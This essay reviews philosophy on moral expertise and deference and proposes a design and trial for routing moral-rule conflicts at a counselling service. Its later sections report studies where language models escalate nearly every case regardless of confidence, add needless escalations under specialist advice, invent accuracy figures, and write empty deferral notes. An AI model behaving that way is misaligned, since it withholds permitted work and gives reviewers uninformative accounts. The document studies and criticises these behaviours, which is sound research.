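Philosophers have long disagreed about whether some people are better than others at moral judgement. Peter Singer argued that some are in *Moral Experts* (1972), at a time when leading philosophers denied that their subject qualified them to tell people what to do. Gilbert Ryle had argued that an honest or charitable person isn't an expert in anything, because knowing right from wrong is largely a matter of caring about it. Singer replied that this is plausible only when one value is at stake. If a wealthy man overpays you, for example, caring about both honesty and charity doesn't settle whether you should tell him or give the money to famine relief.

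Singer argues that reaching a sound moral conclusion requires gathering facts, choosing the relevant ones, combining them with a basic moral position and guarding against one's own bias. In his view, someone who knows moral concepts and arguments well and has plenty of time will do this better, and should therefore reach soundly based conclusions more often than someone with neither advantage.

Skill with concepts and arguments sets philosophers apart, since anyone could have the time and the facts. In *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism*, Singer (2015) describes much of his work as showing people that their beliefs are inconsistent. Most people think it would be seriously wrong to let a child drown in a shallow pond to save an expensive pair of shoes, yet they don't condemn people who fail to save children in poor countries at a similar cost. Singer thinks these beliefs conflict,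 but he accepts that someone could remove the conflict by deciding that it isn't wrong to let the child drown.

A philosopher at the counselling service could help in the same limited way. She might notice that staff disclose threats against strangers more readily than equally serious threats against relatives. She could show them that they need a reason for the difference, but they couldn't work out from consistency alone whether to disclose more or less.

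### McGrath's doubt about finding the experts

McGrath believes that moral questions have objectively right answers and that some people may be better at finding them, but she questions how anyone else could tell who they are. We can check a weather forecaster by looking outside, without knowing any meteorology. But if Singer, a utilitarian, disagrees with a follower of Kant about a contested moral question, we can choose between them only by using our own moral judgement. People with poor judgement will therefore tend to choose experts who share their mistakes.

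*Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* (Sherman, 2014) describes McGrath's argument that, on hotly contested moral questions, we have no more reason to suspect error in our opponents than in ourselves. McGrath argues that there is no uncontroversial, independent way to check who is getting moral questions right, and that long study hasn't brought philosophers to agree.

Credentials don't establish who is best placed to resolve a moral conflict. Singer listed five marks of a moral expert: logical skill, an understanding of moral concepts, knowledge of the main theories, knowledge of the relevant facts, and time to think. McGrath objects that an attentive undergraduate could meet this standard, and that professors who far exceed it still disagree.

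A deferral system uses the reference label as its independent check. On a question of value, the label is itself a moral judgement, so McGrath's doubt also applies to the person who supplied it.

McGrath suggests a partial solution. If two people have often disagreed, and one has usually come to accept the other's view after reflection, that person has some reason to trust the other on questions they still disagree about. The service could ask colleagues to reconsider old conflicts, then record who changed their minds and whose view they adopted. However, this might only identify the most senior or persuasive member of staff.

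Sherman replies that we can have good reason to suspect someone's judgement without knowing who the experts are. McGrath herself came to accept that abolitionists had good reason to think financial interests in the slave trade had skewed their opponents' moral judgement. Sherman notes that we have no independent proof that money distorts moral views, but it distorts people's views on other subjects, so it probably distorts their moral views too.

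Sherman proposes three conditions for claiming an advantage over one's opponents in a moral dispute. Most people with an opinion on the matter must agree that the claimed advantage really is one, the opponents would have to admit this if they thought about it, and there must be a plausible explanation of why they haven't noticed that they lack it. An organisation could use similar conditions to decide when to take someone off a case. Most people, including those it excludes, would accept a rule against deciding a case in which they have money at stake, but few would accept one that excluded everyone without a philosophy degree.

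### Should anyone rely on another person's moral judgement?

Even if the service could identify a reliable judge, relying on her might have a drawback. In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) distinguishes knowing that an action is right from understanding why. People who understand why can follow an explanation, give one in their own words, and work from the reasons to the conclusion and back, including in new but similar cases. Being told the answer doesn't give them these abilities, which they have to develop through practice.

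Hills also argues that an action has moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right. A shopkeeper who gives customers the correct change only because a friend told her to does the right thing, but she does it because of the friend's word rather than for those reasons. Julia Markovits disagrees, and compares the shopkeeper to a patient who takes a medicine because a doctor recommended it. The patient has a good reason to take it without knowing how it works. Hills replies that the patient still lacks the doctor's expertise, and that moral worth depends on having the moral equivalent of that expertise.

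Hills doesn't think relying on someone else is always wrong. She discusses Karen Jones's example of Peter, who opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it in less obvious cases. Jones thinks he should take women's word for it when they call a man sexist, even if he can't see why.

A colleague who receives a deferred case can still act on reasons she understands. Colleagues who stop receiving such cases lose out because they stop practising. Hills's account also suggests a way to test people's judgement. The service could change a detail of an old case, such as whether the client mentioned when his brother gets home, and ask each colleague whether her answer changes and why. Their responses would reveal more than a matching verdict, although someone would still have to judge the explanations.

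Sreenivasan (2015), in *A Plea for Moral Deference*, denies that a lack of understanding is any objection to moral deference. His example is a man whose poor cousin needs somewhere to stay before a job interview. The man could pay for a hotel, offer the floor of his small apartment or ask a friend with more room. He can't work out whether generosity requires him to pay for the hotel, so he asks Gina, who he knows is a reliable judge of generosity. She tells him it doesn't, and he accepts her answer without understanding why.

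If the man cannot come to understand the answer, he can only defer, guess or do nothing. None of these would give him understanding, so the value of understanding is no reason to guess rather than ask Gina. If he could have worked out the answer, he may deserve criticism for not trying, but he would deserve the same criticism if he had guessed. Sreenivasan concludes that the objection is never to deference itself.

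Sreenivasan also has an answer to McGrath's doubt, but only for single virtues. Anyone who understands the word "kind" can recognise clear examples of kindness, and so can notice who reliably acts kindly. It is then reasonable to trust that person about less obvious cases. But judging what is right overall also requires resolving conflicts between values, and a good judge of kindness or generosity may not be able to do that. Sreenivasan thinks experts at overall judgement are scarce, and leaves open whether there is a good way to identify them.

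Eric Wiland takes a nearly opposite view. He argues that what a single duty requires is self-evident, so expertise makes more sense in overall judgement. Sreenivasan replies that this is self-evident only in textbook cases. At the counselling service, Sreenivasan's argument supports trusting the privacy officer about how serious a breach of confidence would be and the safeguarding lead about what protecting the brother requires. It gives much less support to trusting either of them to weigh the breach against the brother's protection, which is what a moral-rule conflict requires.

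### Do philosophers resist irrelevant influences?

Consistency is easier to test than other parts of moral expertise because the tester doesn't need to know the right answer. A good judge's verdict shouldn't depend on the order of two cases or how they are worded. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) found that order affected professional philosophers' judgments about as much as it affected those of two comparison groups.

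In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) then looked for conditions that would reduce the effect. They surveyed 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each person rated two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar on a scale from extremely good to extremely bad. In Switch, someone diverts the boxcar onto a track where it kills one person. The other case was either Push, in which someone shoves a person into the boxcar's path, or Drop, in which someone uses a lever to drop a person there. The researchers randomised the order of the cases. They told half the participants to consider opposing arguments and different versions of each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering.

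People were more likely to give the two cases the same rating if they saw Switch second:

| Group | Same rating, Switch first | Same rating, Switch second |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who saw Push | 24% | 45% |
| Everyone who saw Drop | 46% | 70% |
| Philosophy professors specialising in ethics | 26% | 56% |
| All other philosophers | 42% | 52% |

Because the order was random, the 30-point difference among the ethics specialists suggests that at least three in ten would have answered differently if they had seen the cases the other way round. That estimate is rough, since it comes from only 99 people, and the specialists weren't significantly more affected than other philosophers. But neither specialising in ethics nor claiming expertise on these cases reduced the effect. The instruction to reflect didn't reduce it either, though it raised the median time people spent on the first case from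 49 seconds to 98.

Participants also chose between two programs for responding to a disaster, such as a disease expected to kill 800 people. One program would save 200 people for certain, while the other had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and otherwise saved nobody. In the first problem of this kind they saw, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the outcomes were described as deaths, but 32% did when they were described as lives saved. The figures for other academics were 83% and 43%. At least 47% of the philosophers would therefore have chosen differently if the wording had been changed.

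David Mandel has argued that such answers can be rational if people take "200 will be saved" to mean *at least* 200. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that this explains their results, because the wording had less effect in the second problem participants saw, and experts in framing effects presumably knew that the numbers were meant to be exact.

Later work is slightly more favorable to philosophers. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021) describes a large online study in which Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann tested expert moral philosophers and laypeople for five well-known biases. Some of the biases affected the experts too, but in some cases the experts did slightly better than the laypeople.

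These experiments tested whether people give stable verdicts on short, invented cases, without gathering facts or talking to anyone. Singer's claim is about a different kind of expertise, skill with arguments, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite an earlier study in which philosophy graduate students were much better than comparison groups at evaluating arguments and evidence. The results also don't show how experienced counsellors would judge a real client's message. They do give the service a reason to test its own staff by showing them old cases in different orders and wordings, rather than assume that a qualification makes someone's judgement stable. The router also influences the order in which people see cases, so a colleague who has just handled an emergency might judge the client's message differently from one who has just handled a false alarm.

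### Eligibility before scores

A router can learn reliability from past cases, but it can't learn authority that way, because matching many labels doesn't give anyone the right to decide. Conflicts of interest are also a poor fit for a learned score. They may be too rare to appear in the training data, and a person's own interests may have influenced the labels. A service can deal with both by applying eligibility rules before it compares any scores. If *E*(*x*) is the set of people who may decide case *x*, the router chooses

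the person *j* in *E*(*x*) with the largest α<sub>j</sub>(*x*) − δ<sub>j</sub>.

In the opening table, only the privacy officer may decide, so *E*(*x*) contains one person and the router has no choice to make. Suppose the service also authorises the safeguarding lead. After fees, the lead scores 0.75 and the privacy officer 0.63, so the router sends the lead the client's message. If the lead is a close friend of the client's brother, an eligibility rule removes her from *E*(*x*) and the privacy officer decides.

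The service could instead subtract a penalty of, say, 0.1 from the score of anyone with a conflict of interest. The lead would then still get the message, with 0.65 against 0.63. A high enough score can always outweigh a penalty but not an exclusion. By the router's own measure, excluding the lead adds 0.12 expected errors. Whether that is too much depends partly on whether the labels record what the rule is meant to protect, such as the client's confidence that nobody with a personal stake will decide his case. The fairness limits described earlier apply to averages over many cases, but an eligibility rule must hold in every case.

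Such rules need information that the assistant may not have, like who is friends with whom. The service could show a colleague the names before the message, so that she can withdraw without reading it. The service also needs a deputy for evenings when nobody eligible is on duty, because otherwise the case has to wait or go to someone who shouldn't decide it.

Someone who is ineligible to decide can still contribute. The duty counsellor's knowledge comes from her relationship with the client, but that relationship may also make her reluctant to risk losing his trust. McGrath mentions Montaigne's advice to ask a passing stranger when your own stake in a quarrel clouds your judgement. A stranger would know nothing about this client, so the service could have the counsellor supply the facts and someone less involved decide.

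### Panels and jury learning

Conflict-of-interest rules would exclude the client and his brother, the two people with the most at stake. The service could still consult people in similar positions by convening a panel of former clients and people who have been threatened, as long as none of them is connected to the case. Top-*k* deferral can also consult several people, but it chooses them for their expected accuracy. To represent the groups a decision affects, the service has to reserve places for them in advance.

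Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) built a system around this choice in *Jury Learning*. An ordinary classifier trained on majority labels gives the most weight to whichever groups supplied the most labels. In jury learning, the operator decides how many jury seats each group gets. When judging online abuse, for example, the operator might reserve extra seats for women and Black people, who are often its targets. A model trained on individual labellers' past answers predicts how each labeller would judge a new comment. The system then fills the seats with labellers from the chosen groups and combines their predicted verdicts.

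The composition of a jury can determine the outcome. Suppose 80% of former clients would withhold the client's message, but only 30% of people who have received threats would. A jury of eight former clients and four people who have received threats would cast an average of 7.6 of its 12 votes for *withhold*, so it would probably withhold. With four former clients and eight people who have received threats, the average falls to 5.6, which makes *disclose* more likely.

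When Gordon and colleagues asked practitioners to design juries, the practitioners chose diverse ones, which changed 14% of the classifications. This shows that the choice of jurors matters in practice, but not that the new classifications were better. Jury learning makes the operator state whose judgement counts, which lets other people challenge that choice, but it doesn't determine which jury is right.

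The main objection to using a simulated jury for moral conflicts is that it predicts people's views instead of consulting them. The people it simulates never see the case, so they can't ask what the client meant, hear each other's reasons or change their minds. They also can't refuse to take part in a decision they think the service shouldn't make. Predictions may be least accurate for people whose views are unusual for their group, and a panel might most need to hear those people's reasons. A simulated jury could help the service decide when to convene a real panel, but a client would probably not accept that his case had been judged by people who had never heard of it.

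## Can a learned router send moral-rule conflicts to the right people?

The machine ethics researchers Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson made an early proposal of this kind in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019). They want machines to make some ethical decisions but recommend keeping humans in the loop for others, such as those where people disagree about the ethics. This requires a machine that can detect when people would disagree, and someone to choose which humans to ask.

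No one appears to have published an experiment that trains a router to send real moral-rule conflicts to people with different qualifications. The closest studies mostly test whether language models defer moral decisions at all.

### Models that escalate almost every dilemma

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested eight language models on decisions that people had already made, such as whether to approve a loan or label a Wikipedia comment as toxic. In the first turn of each test, the model read about a case and predicted the human decision. In the second, it saw its prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate the case to a human. Most prompts included an accuracy signal, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700.

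The model should follow Chow's rule, with *c* equal to the penalty for an escalation divided by the penalty for a wrong decision. When an error is four times as bad as an escalation, the model should escalate if its confidence is below 75%. The study uses the human's decision as the reference label, so the human never counts as wrong, and the study is about rejection rather than deferral.

The researchers then estimated each model's implicit threshold, which is the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time if it weren't told how serious an error would be. The thresholds ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, which would escalate most cases even if their predictions were certain to be right. Neither size nor model family predicted a model's threshold. GPT-5-nano's was 91%, although it belongs to the same family as GPT-5-mini.

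Prompts improved these decisions only partly. Telling Qwen3.5-9B that an error was four times as bad as an escalation hardly changed how often it made the choice that ratio favored (63.9%, up from 62.0%). Letting it reason at length didn't help either (61.9%), but doing both raised the rate to 78.8%. For GPT-5-mini, the same combination raised the rate from 64.7% to 87.1%.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, worked much better. Qwen3.5-9B learned from the examples to read the accuracy from the signal, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and escalate if the result was above 1. At 70% accuracy and a ratio of 4, 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, so the model should escalate. After training on three tasks, the model made the right choice in at least 98% of tests, including on a film-recommendation task it hadn't been trained on.

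But when the researchers removed the signal, the model made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%. It then chose correctly about 84% of the time overall, but only 48% to 68% of the time at a ratio of 4. It had learned to apply a threshold to a probability it was given. For a moral conflict, someone would have to decide what counts as right before they could supply that probability.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also gave six of the models dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should save in an accident:

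| Model | Implicit threshold on ordinary tasks | Dilemmas escalated, with signal | Dilemmas escalated, no signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 68% | 71% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 93% | 91% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 98% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 84% | 95% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | 97% | 94% |

The accuracy signal changed the escalation rate by more than three points for only one model, Llama 4 Maverick. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju think the high rates reflect appropriate uncertainty about dilemmas that have no objectively correct answer. Qwen3.5-9B's results give this reading some support. With the signal, the model predicted people's choices correctly 61% of the time. That is above its usual threshold for acting, so on an ordinary task it would probably have acted in most cases, but it still escalated about two-thirds of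 the dilemmas.

On the other hand, a model that escalates nearly everything isn't routing selectively. Suppose one dilemma in five would seriously divide people, and a model escalates 98% of those and 98% of the rest. It catches almost every contested case, but only a fifth of the cases it sends to people are contested, the same share we would expect if it picked cases at random. Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B also escalated heavily on loans and hotel bookings, so their results on the dilemmas may have little to do with ethics. To tell whether the models were routing selectively, we would need to know whether they escalated more often when survey respondents were more divided, but the published rates are averages over all the dilemmas.

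The study also assumes that an escalated case goes back to the person whose choice is the label. A counselling service would send the case to someone else, whose choice might differ from that person's, just as the model's did.

### Models that almost never flip a coin

Research on who should get a donated kidney supports the opposite conclusion. *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) asked 62 people to choose between two patients in each of 15 cases, with "flip a coin" as a third option. People chose the coin in 275 of 930 answers (30%). Another 60 people had to pick a patient.

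The more popular patient in each case got 83% of the votes when people had to choose. When people could flip a coin instead, that patient got 77% if the coin votes were split evenly and 89% if they were discarded. The even split should have roughly matched the forced choice if people flipped a coin only when the patients seemed equally deserving, so the gap suggests they had other reasons too. McElfresh and colleagues discuss other reasons for indecision, such as each patient having a better claim in some respect, or people not wanting to play God. The reason matters for routing, because someone who lacks a fact needs information, while someone who doesn't want the responsibility may need a colleague to take over. A service that recorded only *disclose* or *withhold* would not capture that reason.

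*Who Gets the Kidney?* gave language models the option of flipping a coin to decide which of two patients gets a kidney, and they hardly ever used it. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it the most, but still much less than people did. Replacing the coin flip with "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models.

The researchers then fine-tuned four open models on 3,960 choices made by 132 people. None of the models had chosen to flip a coin before. Afterwards they often did, but in more than 60% of those cases the person had picked a patient. The models also missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped a coin. Some of these errors were probably unavoidable, since the models saw the patients' details but not who was choosing.

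Models of individual people did better. A small neural network trained on 20 of one person's choices predicted that person's other 20 choices, including coin flips, with 76% accuracy on average. Language models that saw the same 20 choices as examples reached only 43% to 54%. This is mildly encouraging for a router that has to learn about each colleague from a short record. However, each patient was described by only three facts, and predicting what someone will decide is easier than predicting whether she will be right.

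Llama 3.3 70B was tested in both lines of research. It escalated nearly all of the driving dilemmas but never flipped a coin in the kidney study's tests at the lowest and highest randomness settings. Escalating gives the decision to someone else, while a coin flip settles it without anyone deciding, so the two options aren't equivalent. Even so, the contrast suggests that how often a model declines to decide depends a lot on the alternatives it is given, so a service would have to test its assistant with the exact options it will have in use.

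How a system combines advice also affects how often it escalates needlessly. *DiscernBench* (Sheshanarayana and Magar, 2026) turned accident and emergency reports into 600 scenarios in which a model must cooperate with a request, refuse it or escalate it. It worded each request in four ways, three of which added pressure such as urgency. When eight models each decided alone, they escalated an average of 3.8% of the cases in which they should have cooperated or refused. When three specialist agents first advised on policy, hidden harm and the need for oversight, the figure rose to 28.3% and overall accuracy fell from 59.1% to 55.5%. Removing the oversight specialist reduced needless escalation in all three models tested without it, in one case from 42% to 23%.

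All the specialists were language models, and the study didn't train a router. "Escalate" meant passing the request to any higher authority or formal review, so the models never had to choose which person to send it to.

### What the person receives

A router can send a case to the right person without giving her a useful explanation of why it needs her judgment. In *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance*, de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González (2026) gave Llama 3.1 70B a written policy and 300 invented banking cases, and let it approve, decline, defer or escalate each one. They then used a checklist to score every deferral on whether it named details of the case and explained why those details prevented a decision. They found that 27% of the deferrals scored too low on at least one of these criteria to be useful to a reviewer. One began, "The case requires further review due to the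 complexity of the situation."

In a second version, fixed rules outside the model handled about a third of the cases, and the share of empty deferrals fell to 7%. But the researchers automatically gave full marks to deferrals generated by the rules. About 41% of the deferrals the model wrote were empty, so its explanations hadn't improved.

The 27% is also uncertain. Its standard error is 14 percentage points, about what a sample of ten deferrals would give, and the difference between 27% and 7% isn't statistically significant. When the researchers removed information from the cases, the figures were 45% and 9%, and that difference was significant. The checklist is crude, since it gives credit for words such as "specifically". The study shows that a model can write an empty deferral while following its written policy, but it doesn't measure how common the problem is in real banks, let alone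 in counselling.

For the client who talked about hurting his brother, a useful note to the recipient would record that the client mentioned when his brother gets home, that he refuses disclosure, and that nobody has asked whether he has a plan. It would also include how his answer could change the decision.

### A design for the counselling service

The service could avoid asking a router to learn the answer to a value conflict. It could break the client's message into smaller questions and use learned estimates only for those with a defensible label:

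| Step | Who handles it here | Source of labels | Does learning theory support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply eligibility rules | The service's software, using rules that staff wrote | None needed | It doesn't supply the rules, but can choose among the people left |
| Settle the facts | Duty counsellor | Later interviews with clients | Yes, under its usual conditions |
| Interpret the rules | Privacy officer | Published rulings | Only for applying existing rulings |
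| Check whether a conflict remains | Assistant | Staff reviews of old cases | Partly |
| Resolve a value conflict | Safeguarding lead and privacy officer | None | No |

The service needs two lists, one of people who may read the message and one of people who may decide what to do about it. If all three colleagues may read it but only the safeguarding lead and the privacy officer may decide, the counsellor can supply facts without making the decision.

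The most pressing factual question is whether the client has a definite plan to hurt his brother tonight. Interviewing each client a few days later could supply training labels. Some labels would be wrong or missing, because some clients won't answer honestly and a client whom the service has reported to the police may not answer at all. They would still be easier to defend than a label of *disclose*.

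Suppose the counsellor is right about such plans 90% of the time, the lead 80% and the privacy officer 60%. After subtracting the earlier fees of 0.12, 0.05 and 0.02, their scores are 0.78, 0.75 and 0.58, so the router asks the counsellor. This is an ordinary deferral problem with several experts, so the Bayes-optimal rule and the consistent losses apply, as long as the service has enough labelled cases and its staff don't change too much.

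This step needs a deadline, since the brother will be home this evening. If the counsellor can't reach the client within, say, 20 minutes, the case should move on with the question marked as unanswered.

The service then has to decide whether what she learned counts as a risk of "immediate serious harm". If it has published a ruling that a violent thought without a plan does not count, and she finds no plan, it can withhold the information. If she learns that the client is waiting outside his brother's house, that counts on any plausible reading of the rule, and the service should disclose it. When no ruling covers the case, the privacy officer has to make one, and past accuracy can't show whether a new ruling is good.

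Hughes and Nguyen (2026), in *The Hard Part Is ∆*, propose a similar way to separate these cases from real value conflicts. Their system runs the case again with better evidence and narrower uncertainty to test whether the conflict disappears. If the conflict persists, or the system is uncertain, it treats the conflict as one of values. The small benchmark published with the proposal checks whether a system follows the procedure, not whether the procedure leads to good decisions.

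The assistant could learn to make this check from old cases that staff have sorted. Homayounirad and colleagues had some success in predicting disagreement directly, though the disagreement was about which values an argument appealed to. Let *p* be the probability that the facts and rulings settle the case. If they do, the lead can decide alone. Otherwise, the lead and the privacy officer decide together. Suppose leaving a real value conflict to one person counts as a loss of 1, and a needless joint decision counts as 0.1. The expected loss is then 1 − *p* if the lead decides alone and 0.1*p* if they decide together, so the lead should decide alone only if *p* is above 1/1.1, or about 91%. This threshold is justified only if staff can agree on which old cases were value conflicts and the service can defend the two losses.

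Now suppose the counsellor reports that the client has no plan but has started following his brother's movements. Everyone puts the chance of an attack at about 5%. The lead thinks that is enough to justify breaking the client's confidence, and the privacy officer doesn't. Since α can't settle this, the service uses a policy it wrote in advance and showed to its clients. The policy might require the two to decide together and record their reasons, and let the director decide if they still disagree after 15 minutes.

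The policy also needs a default for nights when nobody answers. Withholding the information favours the client and disclosing it favours his brother, so choosing the default is a value decision. Someone at the service should make that decision openly so that a programmer doesn't make it unintentionally.

Hughes and Nguyen would let software resolve what remains. Their system scores each option under several moral theories, weights the scores by the designers' confidence in each theory, and picks the option with the highest total. They suggest putting every theory's scores on a scale from 0 to 1. But with only two options, the one a theory favours then scores 1 and the other scores 0. If there are also only two theories, the system always picks the option favoured by the theory with more than half the weight, so the designers settle every conflict between the theories when they choose the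 weights. The method makes that choice visible, but counsellors who must not outsource their decisions couldn't use it to decide a case.

### An experiment to test the design

A trial should separate two changes that the design makes together, namely splitting a case into stages and using a learned router to assign them. That takes four groups:

| | Fixed assignments | Learned assignments |
|---|---|---|
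| One person handles the whole case | A written rota chooses the person | An ordinary router trained on majority labels chooses the person |
| The case goes through stages | Each question always goes to the same role | The router chooses who settles the facts and applies the rulings |

All four groups should use the same eligibility rules. Otherwise the staged groups could do better only because the others sent cases to people who had no right to decide them.

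Each team would have an experienced counsellor, safeguarding lead and privacy officer. The trial would need invented cases, since nobody should assign real threats to experimental groups. The cases in *Who Gets the Kidney?* and the Moral Machine are too simple for this. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) selected 200 everyday dilemmas for which experts had described the competing considerations, and these could help in a pilot. But one of them is a choice between refilling a filter shared with housemates and getting to work on time, so practitioners would need to write more serious cases for the main trial.

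They would write three kinds:

- factual cases, in which the writers decide beforehand whether the client has a plan;
- interpretive cases, in which a published ruling gives the answer;
- value conflicts, in which a separate panel still splits after reading all the facts and rulings.

Only the counsellors would read notes from the client's earlier sessions, so, as in a real service, they would have information that their colleagues and the router lack.

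Before the trial, each participant would judge 40 other cases alone to provide training data. That would reveal only a few mistakes per person, so the router should begin with estimates for each role and adjust them for individuals. During the trial, participants should know that a system sent them the case, because people may decide differently if they know. Half of the cases in every group would come with a structured note listing the missing facts and the conflicting rules, to measure the note's effect.

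For factual cases, the main measure is how often the person handling the question is wrong about whether the client has a plan. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in this error rate from 20% to 15%, at the usual 5% significance level, the trial would need about 900 factual decisions per group. Ten teams per group, each handling 90 factual cases, would provide them, for a total of 40 teams and 120 people. The trial would probably need more, because decisions by the same person tend to resemble each other. For interpretive cases, the measure is agreement with the published ruling.

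Value conflicts have no error rate to measure. The researchers could instead check whether the decision changes when they change the order or wording of a case, and whether the recorded reasons address both rules. They could also ask former clients and people who have received threats whether they would accept the procedure, before telling them the decision. These checks can reveal defects in a procedure but can't prove that its answers are right, because a stable and widely accepted procedure can still lead to bad decisions.

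In the staged groups, the researchers should count both settled cases sent needlessly to a joint decision and value conflicts that one person decided alone. Counting only needless escalations would be misleading. In Sheshanarayana and Magar's tests, Qwen-2.5-7B, deciding alone, never escalated needlessly but chose the right action only 41% of the time. The trial should also record the staff time each case takes and how many people read the client's message. To find empty deferrals, a colleague who hasn't seen the case could read the note and try to name the missing fact, which would be a better test than a checklist of words.

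The researchers could run one more test without new participants. They would train the ordinary router once on labels from safeguarding leads and once on labels from privacy officers, then compare where each version sends the value conflicts. If the two versions send many of the conflicts to different people, then who gets a case depends on the labellers' priorities.

Some results would count against the design. If fixed stages worked as well as learned ones for the same amount of staff time, the service would have no reason to train a router. If one person following a rota did as well as either, it wouldn't need the stages. The design would also fail if settling the facts usually took longer than an urgent case allows, even if its decisions were better. A service could check the timing by running the router in the background while staff handle every case as before.
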